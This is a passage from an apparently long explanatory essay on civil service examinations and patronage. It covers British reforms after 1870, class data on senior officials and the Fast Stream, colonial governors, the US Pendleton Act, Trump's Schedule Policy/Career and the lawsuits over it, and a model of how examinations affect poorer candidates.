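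This method assumes that the two groups would have kept moving together without the Order, as they had in the six years before it. The true effect may be larger, because by 1874 some departments outside the Order had started to copy those inside it. But the size of the fall depends heavily on the Post Office and the Inland Revenue, which together took on 58% of all entrants. The estimated fall is only 22 points if the Inland Revenue is excluded, and 45 if the Post Office is excluded instead.

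Across the service, patronage still accounted for roughly 30–50% of hires each year after the reform. Much of this was legal. Clause VII of the Order in Council let the head of a department bypass the examination for someone with knowledge that people did not normally acquire in the civil service, if the Treasury's ministers agreed. Roger Sinclair Aytoun, a Scottish MP, complained in July 1870 that the clause would create "another species of patronage". Some departments also had older Acts of Parliament that gave them control over their own appointments, and an Order in Council could not override an Act, as Robert Lowe confirmed in the Commons in 1873. Using either exception too often could be embarrassing, because MPs asked questions about it.

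The Admiralty, the Board of Trade, the Colonial Office, the Education Office, the Mint and the Treasury hardly changed how they hired. The Treasury was in this group even though Trevelyan had planned the reform there and its ministers ruled on other departments' requests to use Clause VII. The Inland Revenue, the National Debt Office, the Office of Works and the Stationery Office gave up patronage almost completely. The Home Office and the Foreign Office stayed outside the Order.

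### Routine work and powerful friends

Brufal attributes these differences mainly to the kind of work each department did. An examination could show whether someone would make a good copyist or bookkeeper, but department heads doubted it could show whether he would keep a secret or advise a minister well. When they needed to judge those qualities, they preferred the word of someone they knew. Queen Victoria had a similar worry, and told Gladstone that a young man might come first in ability and still be "very ineligible".

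Brufal sorted posts by job title, treating words such as "assistant", "copyist" and "sorter" as signs of routine work. Departments with more routine posts adopted examinations much faster. By 1875 the reformed departments filled almost all their routine posts by examination but still appointed many of their clerks through patronage. Job titles are a crude guide, though, because many men called "clerk" spent their days copying letters, and Brufal counts "inspector" and "accountant" as routine.

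Favoritism could also explain these results. The posts with the most varied and confidential work were probably also the most attractive ones to give to a friend's son, and a department head would have said he needed someone trustworthy whatever his motive. Brufal looked for signs that departments were protecting the posts most likely to lead to the top, and found no difference between higher-tier clerkships and other posts. This is evidence against favoritism but doesn't rule it out, because a junior clerkship at the Treasury could also lead to the top. Edward Walter Hamilton, for example, entered the Treasury as a clerk in 1870 and eventually led the civil service.

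Political influence also helped departments resist open competition. Those with their own minister used more patronage after 1870 than other reformed departments, and in 1873 their recruits were 43 percentage points more likely to enter through Clause VII. Departments with headquarters in Whitehall, the centre of government, also used the clause more. Brufal argues that influence mattered most where there was little routine work, but the estimates given for that combination imply less patronage, not more. Both the type of work and political connections seem to have mattered, but how they interacted is less certain.

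The offices where officials advised ministers were the last to adopt examinations. A clever outsider in the 1870s had a much better chance of becoming a tax official than of joining the Colonial Office.

### Did examinations work for difficult jobs?

Evidence from India suggests that the sceptical departments were partly wrong about examinations. In *Civil Service Exams and Bureaucrat Performance*, Robertson (2026) compared officials nominated by the East India Company's directors with those who had won their places by examination. Both groups served as district officers in British India between 1846 and 1885. A district officer ran the police, tax collection and general administration of a district, so the work was not routine.

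Among officers in charge of comparable districts, those who had passed the examination were about 18 percentage points more likely than the directors' nominees to win praise in annual performance reviews. The highest scorers accounted for nearly all of this advantage, and famines were about half as common in their districts. The lowest scorers did no better than the nominees on any measure. High scores could therefore identify excellent administrators. However, the reviews recorded only the opinions of superiors, and Robertson found no difference in how much land tax examined officers and nominees collected.

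Robertson also suspects that the examination discriminated against Indians. Candidates who won a place had to pass further tests, and the few Indians among them scored far higher in these than their British colleagues, perhaps because they had needed to be better to get in. But the later tests covered the languages, law and history of India, which would have given Indians an advantage even if the first examination had been fair. The rules on age and place described earlier are stronger evidence that Indians faced an unequal contest.

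In most of the rest of the empire, the Secretary of State for the Colonies kept his patronage over governorships until 1930. Xu's study of how connections affected these governors covers 456 men in 70 colonies. According to Xu's 2017 draft, about 9% were peers and a third had been to Oxford or Cambridge. Xu counted a governor as connected to the Secretary of State if they shared an ancestor, were both peers, had both attended Eton, or had both been to Oxford or Cambridge. Nearly half of the Secretaries of State had gone to Eton.

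Well-connected governors may have differed from others in ability, so Xu compared the same governor during periods when he was and wasn't connected to the Secretary of State. Secretaries of State lasted about three years on average, and a governor who had gone to Eton could become connected when another Etonian took over in London. Governors earned about 10% more while they were connected. When a governor became connected without changing colony, the colony's annual revenue fell by about 4%, mainly because of tax exemptions for settlers, according to Microeconomic Insights. The Warren Fisher reform of 1930, named after the head of the civil service, put appointments under an independent board and closed both gaps.

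Only about a fifth of the governors ever gained or lost a connection, so these results depend on fewer than a hundred men. Xu also counted two men as related if they were up to 16 steps apart in a family tree. Many such relatives had probably never heard of each other, which should make the effect of connections look smaller than it was. The 2017 draft also links each extra year under a connected governor before 1930 to tax revenue in 2010 that was lower by 0.7% of GDP. That is a surprisingly large effect for a practice that had ended eighty years earlier.

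Xu's results do not show that later governors came from humbler families, because a board could appoint on merit and still be choosing among men from elite schools such as Eton.

### The families of senior officials

Examinations slowly replaced patronage at home, but the social background of senior officials changed even more slowly. Kelsall's *Higher Civil Servants in Britain From 1870 to the Present Day* (1955) found that they came mainly from the expensively educated middle classes. Friedman's *Navigating the labyrinth* (2021), a study for the government's advisory Social Mobility Commission, reports that only 7% of senior civil servants came from working-class families in 1929, nearly sixty years after open competition began.

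The government tried to widen recruitment after the Second World War, partly through a new selection board set up in 1945. By 1967 the working-class share of senior officials had risen to 19%, while another 67% had fathers in professional, managerial or technical jobs. More than a third of senior officials had been to private schools, which educated about 7% of the population.

These figures come from a survey for the Fulton Committee's *The Civil Service* (1968), an official report that called the service "still fundamentally the product of the nineteenth-century philosophy" of Northcote and Trevelyan. The committee mainly complained that the service put gifted amateurs in charge of work that needed specialists. It also thought officials knew too little about life outside Whitehall, partly because most had joined straight from school or university and stayed until they retired. It was disappointed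 that direct recruitment to the administrative class, the top tier of the service, had not broadened more since the war.

Figures for new recruits support the committee. Hansard's *administration group* gives the occupations of recruits' parents for nine years between 1964 and 1975, using the five classes of the official scheme. In each year, 68% to 84% of recruits had parents in the top two classes, and 1% to 7% had parents in the bottom two. The share from the top two classes was the same in 1975 as in 1964. The figures do not give an exact working-class share because the third of the five classes mixed office workers with skilled manual workers. Since direct recruitment had broadened so little, some of the rise in working-class senior officials between 1929 and 1967 may have come through promotion from lower grades.

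Women were even scarcer at the top. *Old School-Tie Still Powerful* (1969), an article in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*, reported that women then made up 8% of the administrative class and 44% of other groups. About three-fifths of the women in the administrative class were single, compared with just over a tenth of the men. The balance of men and women has since changed far more than the class make-up. Women held 17% of senior posts in 1996 and 45% in 2019.

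The share of recruits from Oxford and Cambridge has also fallen. Hansard (1986) records that the two universities had educated 38 of that year's 81 new entrants to the administrative training grades, or 47%. In 2025 they accounted for 15% of successful candidates for the Fast Stream, the main graduate programme for training future leaders of the service. But the Fast Stream is much larger than the 1986 intake and includes schemes for specialists in fields such as digital technology and human resources. The number of successful Oxford and Cambridge graduates tripled, to 114, so part of the fall in their share reflects the wider range of jobs.

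The evidence on private schooling is also mixed. Talbot (2015) reported that 27% of the "Top 200" civil servants had been to private schools, after a long decline, compared with 70% of judges and 54% of company chief executives. But the Social Mobility and Child Poverty Commission's *social diversity in the civil service* (2014) found that 55% of permanent secretaries, the officials who run whole departments, had been to private schools, and Friedman gives 59% for 2019. By this measure, the very top of the service resembled the old elite much more than the level just below it did.

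### From junior grades to the top

Friedman's study uses a 2019 survey of more than 300,000 civil servants, about two-thirds of the total. It asked what job the main earner in the family had done when the official was 14. The working-class share shrinks at every step up the ladder:

| Grade | Working-class families | Professional or managerial families |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative assistants and officers (most junior) | 43% | 45% |
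| Executive officers | 39% | 49% |
| Higher and senior executive officers | 32% | 57% |
| Grades 6 and 7 | 24% | 65% |
| Senior Civil Service | 18% | 72% |

In the UK workforce, 39% came from working-class families and 37% from professional or managerial ones. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that someone from a professional family was about four times as likely to be a senior civil servant as someone from a working-class family.

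The Commission compared the 18% with the 19% of 1967 and concluded that the social make-up of senior officials had barely changed. Full Fact's *Are senior civil servants really as privileged as they were 50 years ago?* objected that the working class had since shrunk a great deal. If fewer people grow up in working-class families but their share of senior posts stays the same, each of them has a better chance of reaching one than before. Friedman's report makes the same point, and estimates that the advantage of a professional background in reaching senior posts had fallen by about half.

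The table is a snapshot and does not follow anyone's career, so it cannot show on its own whether managers promote people unfairly. People also join at different levels. A graduate who enters through the Fast Stream starts above the two most junior grades and typically reaches Grade 7 in about three years, according to the Institute for Government's *Civil service fast stream*. Many people in junior grades never had that opportunity. The gap is therefore due partly to who gets which entry job and partly to promotion afterwards.

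Friedman's evidence on promotion comes from 104 interviews with officials at Grade 7 and above. They described certain jobs, such as working in a minister's private office, as fast routes to promotion. People often learned about these jobs from senior colleagues, who tended to help those with backgrounds like their own. Working-class officials also felt at a disadvantage in policy work because of an unwritten code that Friedman calls "studied neutrality": a standard upper-class accent, an understated manner and a fondness for displaying knowledge unrelated to the job. This code may resemble the "sort of freemasonry" that Robert Lowe had wanted higher officials to share. The interviewees were volunteers, however, so people with strong feelings about class may have been more likely to take part.

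Working-class officials were also scarcest near the centre of power. They made up 12% of staff at the Treasury, compared with 45% at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. They held 19% of policy jobs and 40% of operational ones. London had a fifth of all civil servants but two-thirds of the senior ones, and working-class people who had grown up elsewhere often could not afford to move there. The Treasury was one of the departments that resisted open competition in the 1870s, but so much has changed since then that there may be no direct link.

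### The Fast Stream and reserved internships

Applicants to the Fast Stream take online tests and then go through a half-day assessment, and for most schemes they also face a final selection board. In 2025, 72,691 people applied and 754 succeeded, a success rate of 1%. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Fast Stream* (2025) data show how chances varied with background:

| Background | Share of applicants | Share of successful candidates | Success rate |
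|---|---|---|---|
| Parents in professional or managerial jobs | 60.2% | 72.6% | 1.3% |
| Parents in intermediate jobs | 18.8% | 12.9% | 0.7% |
| Parents in routine or manual jobs | 21.0% | 14.5% | 0.7% |

These percentages leave out people whose parents' occupation is unknown. Ninety-five successful candidates had parents in routine or manual jobs. If applicants from this group had succeeded in proportion to their share of applications, there would have been about 138, or 43 more.

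The gap isn't new, but its size varies. In the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Fast Stream Recruitment Data 2023*, people from these families made up 19.8% of applicants and 15.9% of successful candidates. In the 2024 edition, the figures were 20.8% and 11.6%.

Differences in education may explain much of it. In 2025, 4.7% of applicants from Oxford and Cambridge succeeded, compared with 0.4% of those from universities outside the research-intensive Russell Group. Applicants who had attended private school without a bursary were about two and a half times as likely to succeed as those from non-selective state schools. But the published tables do not break down success rates by both class and test score, so they do not show whether equally strong candidates from different families had equal chances. The Fast Stream could satisfy the principle of careers open to talents and still fall well short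 of fair equality of opportunity.

In August 2025 the government decided to reserve its main summer internship programme for undergraduates from "lower socio-economic backgrounds", again judged by their parents' jobs when the students were 14. In *Civil service internship scheme now targets only 'working class' applicants*, Dunton (2025) reported that the rule would apply to about 200 places from 2026. The internships last six to eight weeks and pay £430 a week. Interns who do well can go straight to the final stages of Fast Stream selection if they apply after graduating.

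Pat McFadden, the minister responsible, told the BBC that government makes better decisions when it understands the people it serves (*Civil service interns must be working class, government says*). The programme's own record was a stronger argument for the change. Of the students selected for internships in 2025, before the change, 76% had parents in professional or managerial jobs and only 12% had parents in routine or manual jobs. The internships were therefore even more skewed towards privileged students than the Fast Stream itself, and gave useful experience mostly to people who already had other advantages.

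Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to scrap "all this rubbish and hire the best people". Her colleague Mike Wood said the scheme told young people outside a particular social profile that they were no longer welcome. Du Mu made a similar complaint in 846 about excluding high officials' sons from the Chinese examinations. The parallel is only partial, because Li Deyu was restricting access to office itself and McFadden only to preparation for it. Students who cannot become interns can still apply to the Fast Stream, and former interns who skip the early rounds still have to pass the final stages. But skipping those rounds is a valuable advantage when only one applicant in a hundred succeeds, so the critics are right that the internships offer more than work experience.

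They could also object to how the government decided who is eligible. The official scheme puts nurses and teachers in the professional group, and electricians and train drivers in the working class. A nurse's daughter therefore cannot apply, while a train driver's son can, even if his family had more money. The children of secretaries and small shopkeepers, who belong to the intermediate group, cannot apply either. In 2025 their success rate in the Fast Stream was as low as that of applicants from working-class families, although it had been higher in the two previous years.

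Any simple rule will produce cases like these, and letting students classify themselves would probably be worse. Friedman found that a quarter of the civil servants who described their background as disadvantaged had grown up privileged, and that they often pointed to a grandparent's struggles. Students also now have a reason to misreport their parents' jobs, as Chinese candidates lied about where they lived to benefit from regional quotas.

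The scheme could close the gap of 43 at entry if about one in five of the 200 interns won a Fast Stream place that would otherwise have gone to someone from a more privileged family. The scheme would do little for people already in junior grades. Dave Penman, who leads the senior civil servants' union, welcomed the internships but warned that people from disadvantaged backgrounds do not always advance after joining the service.

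## What did the Pendleton Act change, and has it lasted?

By 1870, when Britain made open competition the normal way into most home departments, American parties had been giving federal jobs to their supporters for about forty years. The Pendleton Act of 1883 stopped parties from giving out about a tenth of those jobs, and its rules spread to most of the others over the next seventy years. President Donald Trump has made thousands of senior officials easier to dismiss, and as of December 2026 the courts are still deciding whether this is legal.

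### The spoils system

Under the spoils system, the party that won the presidency replaced officials with its own supporters. *Celebrating 143 years of the merit-based civil service* (Maffucci, 2026) traces the practice to Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829. Jackson defended it as democratic because he thought that any intelligent man could learn most public duties and that nobody had a better right to a government post than anyone else.

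Parties also collected a set share of their appointees' salaries, called an assessment. In 1882 the Republican congressional campaign committee asked federal employees for 2%, or $24 from a clerk earning $1,200 a year. Employees who refused risked their jobs. The money helped pay for the campaigns that kept these employees in their jobs.

As in Britain, having a sponsor helped applicants. *Who Benefits from Meritocracy?* (Moreira and Pérez, 2022) cites a study of application files from the 1860s that found 71% of the women appointed to federal jobs had a recommendation from a member of Congress. Generals, governors, bankers and clergymen also wrote letters for applicants.

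The system became harder to run as the government grew. According to Maffucci, the government had fewer than 5,000 employees in 1816, more than 50,000 in 1871 and more than 100,000 a decade later, and filling posts took up more and more of the president's time. Thomas Jenckes, a Republican congressman, introduced the first reform bill in 1865. Congress created a commission in 1871 to advise President Ulysses Grant on reform, but stopped funding it in 1875. Many members of Congress had little reason to support a reform that would leave them fewer jobs to hand out.

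### Garfield's murder and the next election

In July 1881 a disappointed office-seeker shot President James Garfield, who died that September. Reformers could now call him a victim of the spoils system, and George Pendleton, a Democratic senator from Ohio, introduced a civil service bill.

But Congress did not pass the bill until sixteen months after Garfield's death. Republicans changed their position after the Democrats won the House of Representatives in November 1882. They began to fear that they would lose the presidency in 1884, and that a Democratic president could then dismiss Republican officeholders all over the country. They backed the bill to protect those officeholders, and it passed before the new House met. President Chester Arthur signed it in January 1883. The Democrat Grover Cleveland won the next presidential election, as Republicans had feared.

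This motive makes sense even though the Act gave officials no general protection from dismissal. Cleveland could still fire a Republican clerk, but he couldn't give the vacancy to any Democrat he liked, because the new clerk had to come from near the top of an examination list. Firing the clerk would do little for his party, so he had less reason to do it.

In China, the examinations may have made ministers less secure. An American party, by contrast, mainly wanted vacancies for its own people, and an open examination made those vacancies less useful to the party.

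### From examination to appointment

The Act created a Civil Service Commission to run the examinations and required that they be practical. Moreira and Pérez describe the exams for clerks and copyists, the most common jobs, which covered spelling, copying, handwriting and arithmetic. Clerks might also face questions on bookkeeping or American history. These exams included no algebra or foreign languages, and the Commission said that an ordinary public school taught everything a candidate needed. Specialists sat extra exams, such as the Department of Agriculture's exam for "meteorological clerks".

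This was very different from Benjamin Jowett's plan to test British candidates on classical literature and moral philosophy. American candidates also had less far to travel than Indians who wanted to join the Indian Civil Service, because the Commission held examinations in every state, 286 in all between June 1892 and June 1893.

Examiners marked the papers without knowing who had written them, and the Commission listed everyone who passed. When a post fell vacant, the Commission sent the department the names of the four highest scorers, and the department had to choose one of them. From 1888 it sent only three names. An official could still choose a friend or a fellow party member, but only from among these top scorers.

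The Act also divided appointments to the departments in Washington among the states according to population. Candidates had to come from the states furthest below their share. If Ohio had too few posts and Maryland too many, a Marylander with a very high score could wait while a lower-scoring Ohioan was appointed. In effect, candidates competed against people from their own state, as Chinese candidates had competed within their own province after 1712. But an American state's share, unlike a Chinese province's, did not depend on how many of its people applied.

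The Act also let departments specify whether they wanted a man or a woman. Between 1883 and 1893, 85% of the people the Washington departments appointed by examination were men.

About 30,000 people took examinations for the Washington departments in that decade. Roughly 65% passed, but by 1893 only 23% of those who passed had received a post. A candidate therefore had about a 15% chance of getting a job, which was much better than the odds in late imperial China.

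### What the Act left to the parties

In Washington, the classified service at first covered only clerical and technical jobs that paid between $900 and $1,800 a year. Labourers, bureau chiefs and officials who needed the Senate's approval were exempt. Elsewhere, the rules covered only jobs that paid $900 or more in customs districts and post offices with at least 50 employees.

The Act covered about 60% of jobs in the Washington departments but only about 10% of federal jobs overall. Parties still filled the most powerful posts and the great majority of low-ranking ones. In Britain, Gladstone had also exempted certain senior posts from open competition in 1870, so neither country at first used examinations to decide who would run the government.

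The Act prohibited dismissing any federal employee for refusing to pay a political assessment or do political work, whether or not the job required an examination. Otherwise, the Commission admitted, superiors could still remove people "for even the most partisan and selfish reasons".

### How the classified service grew

The president could add posts to the classified service by order, and the people already in those posts normally kept them without taking an examination. An outgoing president could therefore protect his appointees by filling posts with supporters while patronage was still legal there, then classifying the posts so that any replacements would have to take an examination.

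After losing the election of 1888, Cleveland ordered the Railway Mail Service into the classified service, which protected its patronage appointees. The presidency changed parties in 1885, 1889, 1893 and 1897, so each party had reasons to use this method against the other. The merit system therefore grew partly through such protection, but when these appointees retired or died, the government had to fill their posts by examination. By the 1950s the system covered roughly 90% of federal jobs.

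Protection from dismissal came later. *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed by the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers, traces it to the Lloyd-La Follette Act of 1912. The act required a superior to have a proper cause for removing a classified employee, put the reasons in writing, and let the employee respond.

These protections made the service more stable but gave new presidents less control over it. In 1953 Dwight Eisenhower, the first Republican president in twenty years, created Schedule C, a list of confidential and policy-making posts whose holders would change with the administration. The Civil Service Commission wanted a clear line between these posts and the career service. Officials under Richard Nixon looked for ways around the merit rules, and after the scandals of his presidency Congress passed the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. The act kept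 the distinction by protecting career staff and exempting political posts from those protections.

When Trump began his second term in January 2025, around 4,000 of the federal government's roughly 2.3 million employees, fewer than one in five hundred, were political appointees whom the president could freely choose. Under the spoils system, a new president could have replaced most of the workforce.

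### Did the government work better?

Moreira and Pérez studied the customs service in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (2021). Customs duties were the federal government's largest source of revenue when the Act passed. The Act required examinations only in large customs districts, so the two economists could compare those districts with the rest.

The Act improved the professional backgrounds of the employees it covered, and fewer of them left. But the districts did not collect revenue any more cheaply, partly because they hired more people for exempt jobs, which distorted the balance between ranks.

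This could cancel out the benefit. Suppose, for example, that better clerks let a customs house do the same work with two fewer people, and its head then hires three party workers as labourers. The clerks have improved, but it now costs more to collect each dollar. The head of a customs district was himself a political appointee, so he still had supporters to reward, and he could give them the jobs that required no examination.

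The results for the post office were better. Abhay Aneja and Guo Xu found in a 2024 article that the reform reduced delivery errors and raised productivity. The gains were largest in election years, when the reform also reduced turnover most. Before the reform, post offices had lost experienced staff in those years to make room for party workers.

The nature of the work probably explains part of the difference between the two services. A postal worker who knows the streets and the names on the letters makes fewer mistakes than a newcomer, so keeping staff through an election brings a quick benefit. Customs revenue depended heavily on tariffs and the volume of trade through a port, which even a good clerk could not change. The two studies also measured different things, and a customs house could have become more accurate or more honest without becoming cheaper to run.

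Turnover fell in the customs service too, so keeping experienced people was not enough to lower costs. Robertson's study of district officers in British India had similarly mixed results. There is fairly good American evidence that the Pendleton Act produced a steadier and better qualified workforce. The Act made the post office more efficient, but apparently not the customs service.

### Schedule Policy/Career

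In October 2020, Trump issued an executive order creating a new category of federal jobs called Schedule F, whose holders would lose most of their protection from dismissal. Joe Biden revoked the order in 2021. Trump revived it on the first day of his second term under the name Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, issued the final rule in February 2026.

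On 3 June 2026 Trump signed the order that put the first posts into the new category. The order's 229-page list names more than 4,800 positions held by about 8,000 people, according to Bednar's *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). About 97% of the positions are at or above the top grade of the main federal pay scale. People in the listed positions can no longer appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal, demotion or suspension. Five days later Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, sent agencies instructions and a sample dismissal letter in *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026).

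Eight thousand people are only about one in 290 federal employees. But adding them to the 4,000 or so political appointees roughly triples the number of officials the administration can dismiss at will. The effect varies greatly between agencies. The Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget and oversees the other agencies, had 137 positions on the list and a staff of 518. The Department of Agriculture had 81 on the list and a staff of more than 74,000.

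The number may grow. OPM had expected to move about 50,000 positions. A senior official said in June that there were no plans to add more, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career*. But Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* that by August the State Department was looking for more posts to convert. Wagner (2026) reported in *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* that other agencies had begun to advertise vacancies as being in Schedule Policy/Career or planned for it.

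### Accountability or patronage?

In its June order, the administration defends the change as "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President". Trump has long complained that job protections let a "deep state" of career officials resist his agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will*. On this view, voters choose a president to carry out a programme, and they cannot fairly blame him for failing if officials who write the rules and manage the budgets can obstruct him and keep their jobs.

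This argument has some force. A president who appoints 4,000 people has to rely on more than two million others he did not choose. Eisenhower created Schedule C for a related reason. Kupor also told reporters that the new category was not a tool for mass layoffs and that agencies would judge each person on merit.

Critics reply that officials also answer to Congress, because it passes the laws they carry out. An official who can lose his job without explanation has a strong reason to keep quiet when an instruction looks unlawful. The Government Accountability Project argues in its complaint that the real purpose is to install loyalists. It quotes JD Vance, who said before becoming vice president that he would advise Trump to fire mid-level officials and "replace them with our people".

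Bednar, a law professor who opposes the change, warns that it could politicize the workforce more than anything since the spoils system. He also found that the list did not closely match the order's stated purpose of covering only people who shape policy. Many of the positions involve internal management, such as purchasing, personnel and budgets, and the list includes epidemiologists and other scientists whose part in making policy is unclear. But managers decide what everyone else does each day, so a president who wanted closer control of the government would have good reason to start with them.

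The comparison with the spoils system is only partly fair. The Pendleton Act exempted bureau chiefs and gave nobody general protection from dismissal, so a president in 1884 had far more power over senior officials than the June order gives Trump. The order mainly removes the protections that Congress added in 1912 and 1978 for the people it covers.

Whether patronage follows will depend largely on how agencies fill the vacancies. If they choose new officials by neutral competition, easier dismissal will give the president more obedient officials but few jobs to hand out. Classified clerks were in roughly this position after 1883. If the administration can dismiss officials freely and also favor its supporters when replacing them, it will have the essential parts of the old system, though for far fewer and more senior jobs.

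### A question about the president's orders

The dispute over job applications therefore matters as much as the dispute over dismissals. The Trump administration's Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 added four short essay questions to federal job applications. One asked applicants to name one of Trump's executive orders and explain how they would help advance it.

The question invited applicants to pick a policy they liked, and so to show their politics. The administration could reasonably want recruits who would carry out its policies, but a neutral service needs to know whether applicants would follow lawful instructions they disagreed with, and the question did not test that. An examiner who marked a clerk's anonymous arithmetic paper in 1883 could not have learned from it how the clerk voted.

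The question also applied far beyond policy jobs, to posts at or above the fifth of the fifteen grades on the main pay scale. The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE) and two other unions challenged it in court. On 11 September 2026 Judge George O'Toole ruled that the question probably violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and suspended its use across the country. OPM has since replaced the question and told agencies to ignore the answers already received.

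### The court cases

The latest available records of the two Washington cases show no ruling on whether Schedule Policy/Career itself is lawful. In the Government Accountability Project's case, the government asked the judge in August to dismiss the suit, and the two sides were still filing arguments in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*. The Clearinghouse's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump* records that on 7 October the government also asked for dismissal of a similar case, brought by a union of Treasury and other federal employees. Another group of unions and campaigners combined their lawsuits in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions Re-up Suit Against Trump Rule for Federal Worker Firings* (2026).

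Much depends on the meaning of a phrase in the 1978 Act, which withholds protection from posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". The Government Accountability Project argues that Congress used the phrase as a technical term for political appointees, so it cannot apply to career staff. The administration reads it as describing an official's duties. Bednar suspects that the administration began with senior managers because they fit that reading best, and that a victory in court would make it easier to add other posts later.

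The challengers also have an argument that does not depend on the phrase. Officials who already had protection from dismissal arguably had a property right in it, and the Constitution does not let the government take that away without notice and a hearing. If the courts accepted only this argument, the administration might still be able to put newly hired officials in the category. Bednar expects the challengers to do better in the lower courts than in the Supreme Court.

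AFGE and three other unions also sued in August 2026 over a rule that lets OPM declare current employees unsuitable, order their removal and then hear their appeals itself. AFGE had won a ruling in September 2025 against OPM's part in the mass firing of probationary employees, most of them recent recruits. The government appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments in August 2026.

Other cases could matter more than any of these. In some dismissals the administration has relied directly on Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president, and argued that the 1978 Act cannot limit that power. Judge Jesse Furman rejected the argument in October 2026, saying it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In December another judge let a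 dismissed immigration judge go ahead with a similar challenge (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

In June, a federal appeals court agreed to hear one of these cases with all its judges instead of the usual three. Wagner (2026) notes in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* that courts reserve this step for the most important disputes. If the higher courts accept the Article II argument in full, a president will be able to dismiss career officials throughout the executive branch regardless of what Congress has enacted, and whether an official is on the Schedule Policy/Career list will hardly matter.

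## When do examinations help the poor, and when do they exclude them?

After the Pendleton Act of 1883 required examinations for some federal jobs, the Washington departments filled a smaller share of those jobs with immigrants, immigrants' sons and men from the poorest families. Examinations have helped outsiders in other places, and much of the difference depends on who had useful connections before they were introduced.

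### Who gained and who lost after 1883

Moreira and Pérez digitized the government's staff registers from 1871 to 1893, which give each employee's name, birthplace, job and salary. They looked for the same men as children in the censuses of 1850 to 1880, which recorded fathers' occupations and, in 1860 and 1870, the value of each family's property. The Act exempted labourers at the bottom of the Washington departments and bureau chiefs at the top, so Moreira and Pérez could compare new recruits in examined and exempt jobs before and after the reform.

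Examinations brought in men from families about six percentiles higher in the national wealth ranking. The share of recruits whose fathers were professionals rose by five percentage points, from about 11%, while the share whose fathers were manual workers fell by six. The share who were immigrants fell by four points, and the share who were sons of immigrants fell by seven. Poor English was not the only reason, since the share of immigrants from English-speaking countries also fell.

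The richest fifth of families supplied about 35% of recruits to these jobs both before and after the reform. The second-richest fifth's share rose from about 15% to 25%, and most of that gain came out of the poorest fifth's share. The Civil Service Commission believed that Black applicants were doing better under the new system, but Moreira and Pérez found no change in the low share of recruits who were Black.

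The examinations were not especially hard. The largest group of applicants had attended only an ordinary public school, and 55% of them passed. Yet recruits came from richer families even in the clerk and copyist jobs, which had the simplest papers. This effect was largest at first and then settled at a lower level, perhaps because poorer applicants needed time to learn what the examiners wanted. It shrank even though private tutors were advertising within a year, which might have widened the gap as richer families paid for coaching.

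The study's main weakness is that Moreira and Pérez could find full family information for only 12% of the men. A man was included only if an American census recorded him living with his parents at 17 or younger, so the wealth figures leave out anyone who immigrated as an adult. These omissions would distort the results only if the kind of man they could trace had changed in examined jobs but not in exempt ones. They found that men who had entered by examination were no easier or harder to trace than others. The fall in the number of immigrants is the most secure finding, because the registers recorded birthplaces directly and the fall also appears in the full data.

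The study also does not settle whether the reform left poor people worse off overall. A labourer's son might lose his chance of a clerkship while his family gained from a more reliable postal service. Moreira and Pérez say they are not recommending patronage.

### Education against connections

Their explanation is a simple model. Let *e* be a candidate's education, *c* his connections, and α a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much education counts. The government ranks candidates by

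α*e* + (1 − α)*c*

and hires from the top until it has filled its posts. Introducing an examination raises α.

Suppose one man has 8 points for education and 2 for connections, and another has 3 and 7. If α, the weight on education, is 0.2, the first man scores 3.2 and the second 6.2. If α is 0.8, the first scores 6.8 and the second 3.8. The first man is an educated outsider, the type who gains most from an examination. A man with 8 points for both would get in under either weighting, which may be why the richest fifth of families neither gained nor lost.

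Whether the change helps the poor depends on how education and connections are spread across classes. In a simple example, a middle class and a lower class have 1,000 people each. The government fills posts from each class in proportion to how many of its members have what the government selects for.

| What the government looks for | Middle class | Lower class | Lower-class share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
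| Connections through a political party | 300 | 250 | 45% |
| Connections through family | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| Education | 600 | 200 | 25% |

An examination helps the lower class when its disadvantage in education is smaller than its disadvantage in connections. If connections are hereditary, an examination raises the lower class's share of jobs from 4% to 25%. If a party has been handing out jobs in return for votes, the same examination cuts that share from 45% to 25%.

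In the example, the lower class would need 500 educated members instead of 200 to keep its 45% share after the party loses control of the jobs. Even where the examination helps, the lower class gets a quarter of the posts although it makes up half the population, so the reform can benefit the poor and still leave them far from fair equality of opportunity.

American government before 1883 resembled the first row of the table. The four lower fifths of the wealth distribution each supplied about 15% of recruits to the jobs that later required examinations, even though richer children were more likely to go to school. In private offices, by contrast, a man's chance of a white-collar job rose steadily with his parents' wealth. Moreira and Pérez attribute the difference to the political parties, whose urban organizations gave working-class and immigrant supporters jobs in return for votes and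 campaign work.

Several other findings fit this account. Examined recruits were eight percentage points more likely to have worked in a profession before joining the government, and they came from counties with more schools and teachers per head. In clerical jobs, they were less likely to have grown up in Washington, to have a father in federal service, or to come from a county that had voted for the president's party. The shift towards better-off families was about twice as large in states where rich children were much more likely than poor ones to attend school. The model predicts this because candidates effectively competed against others from their own state.

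Part of the change may have come from who applied. Examinations may have made government jobs more respectable and attracted richer applicants, or they may have discouraged poorer ones. Moreira and Pérez could not fully separate these changes in who applied from how examinations selected among applicants. But a general rise in prestige would not easily explain why the effect depended so much on schooling in each state, or why it came so quickly.

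### China, Britain and India in the same terms

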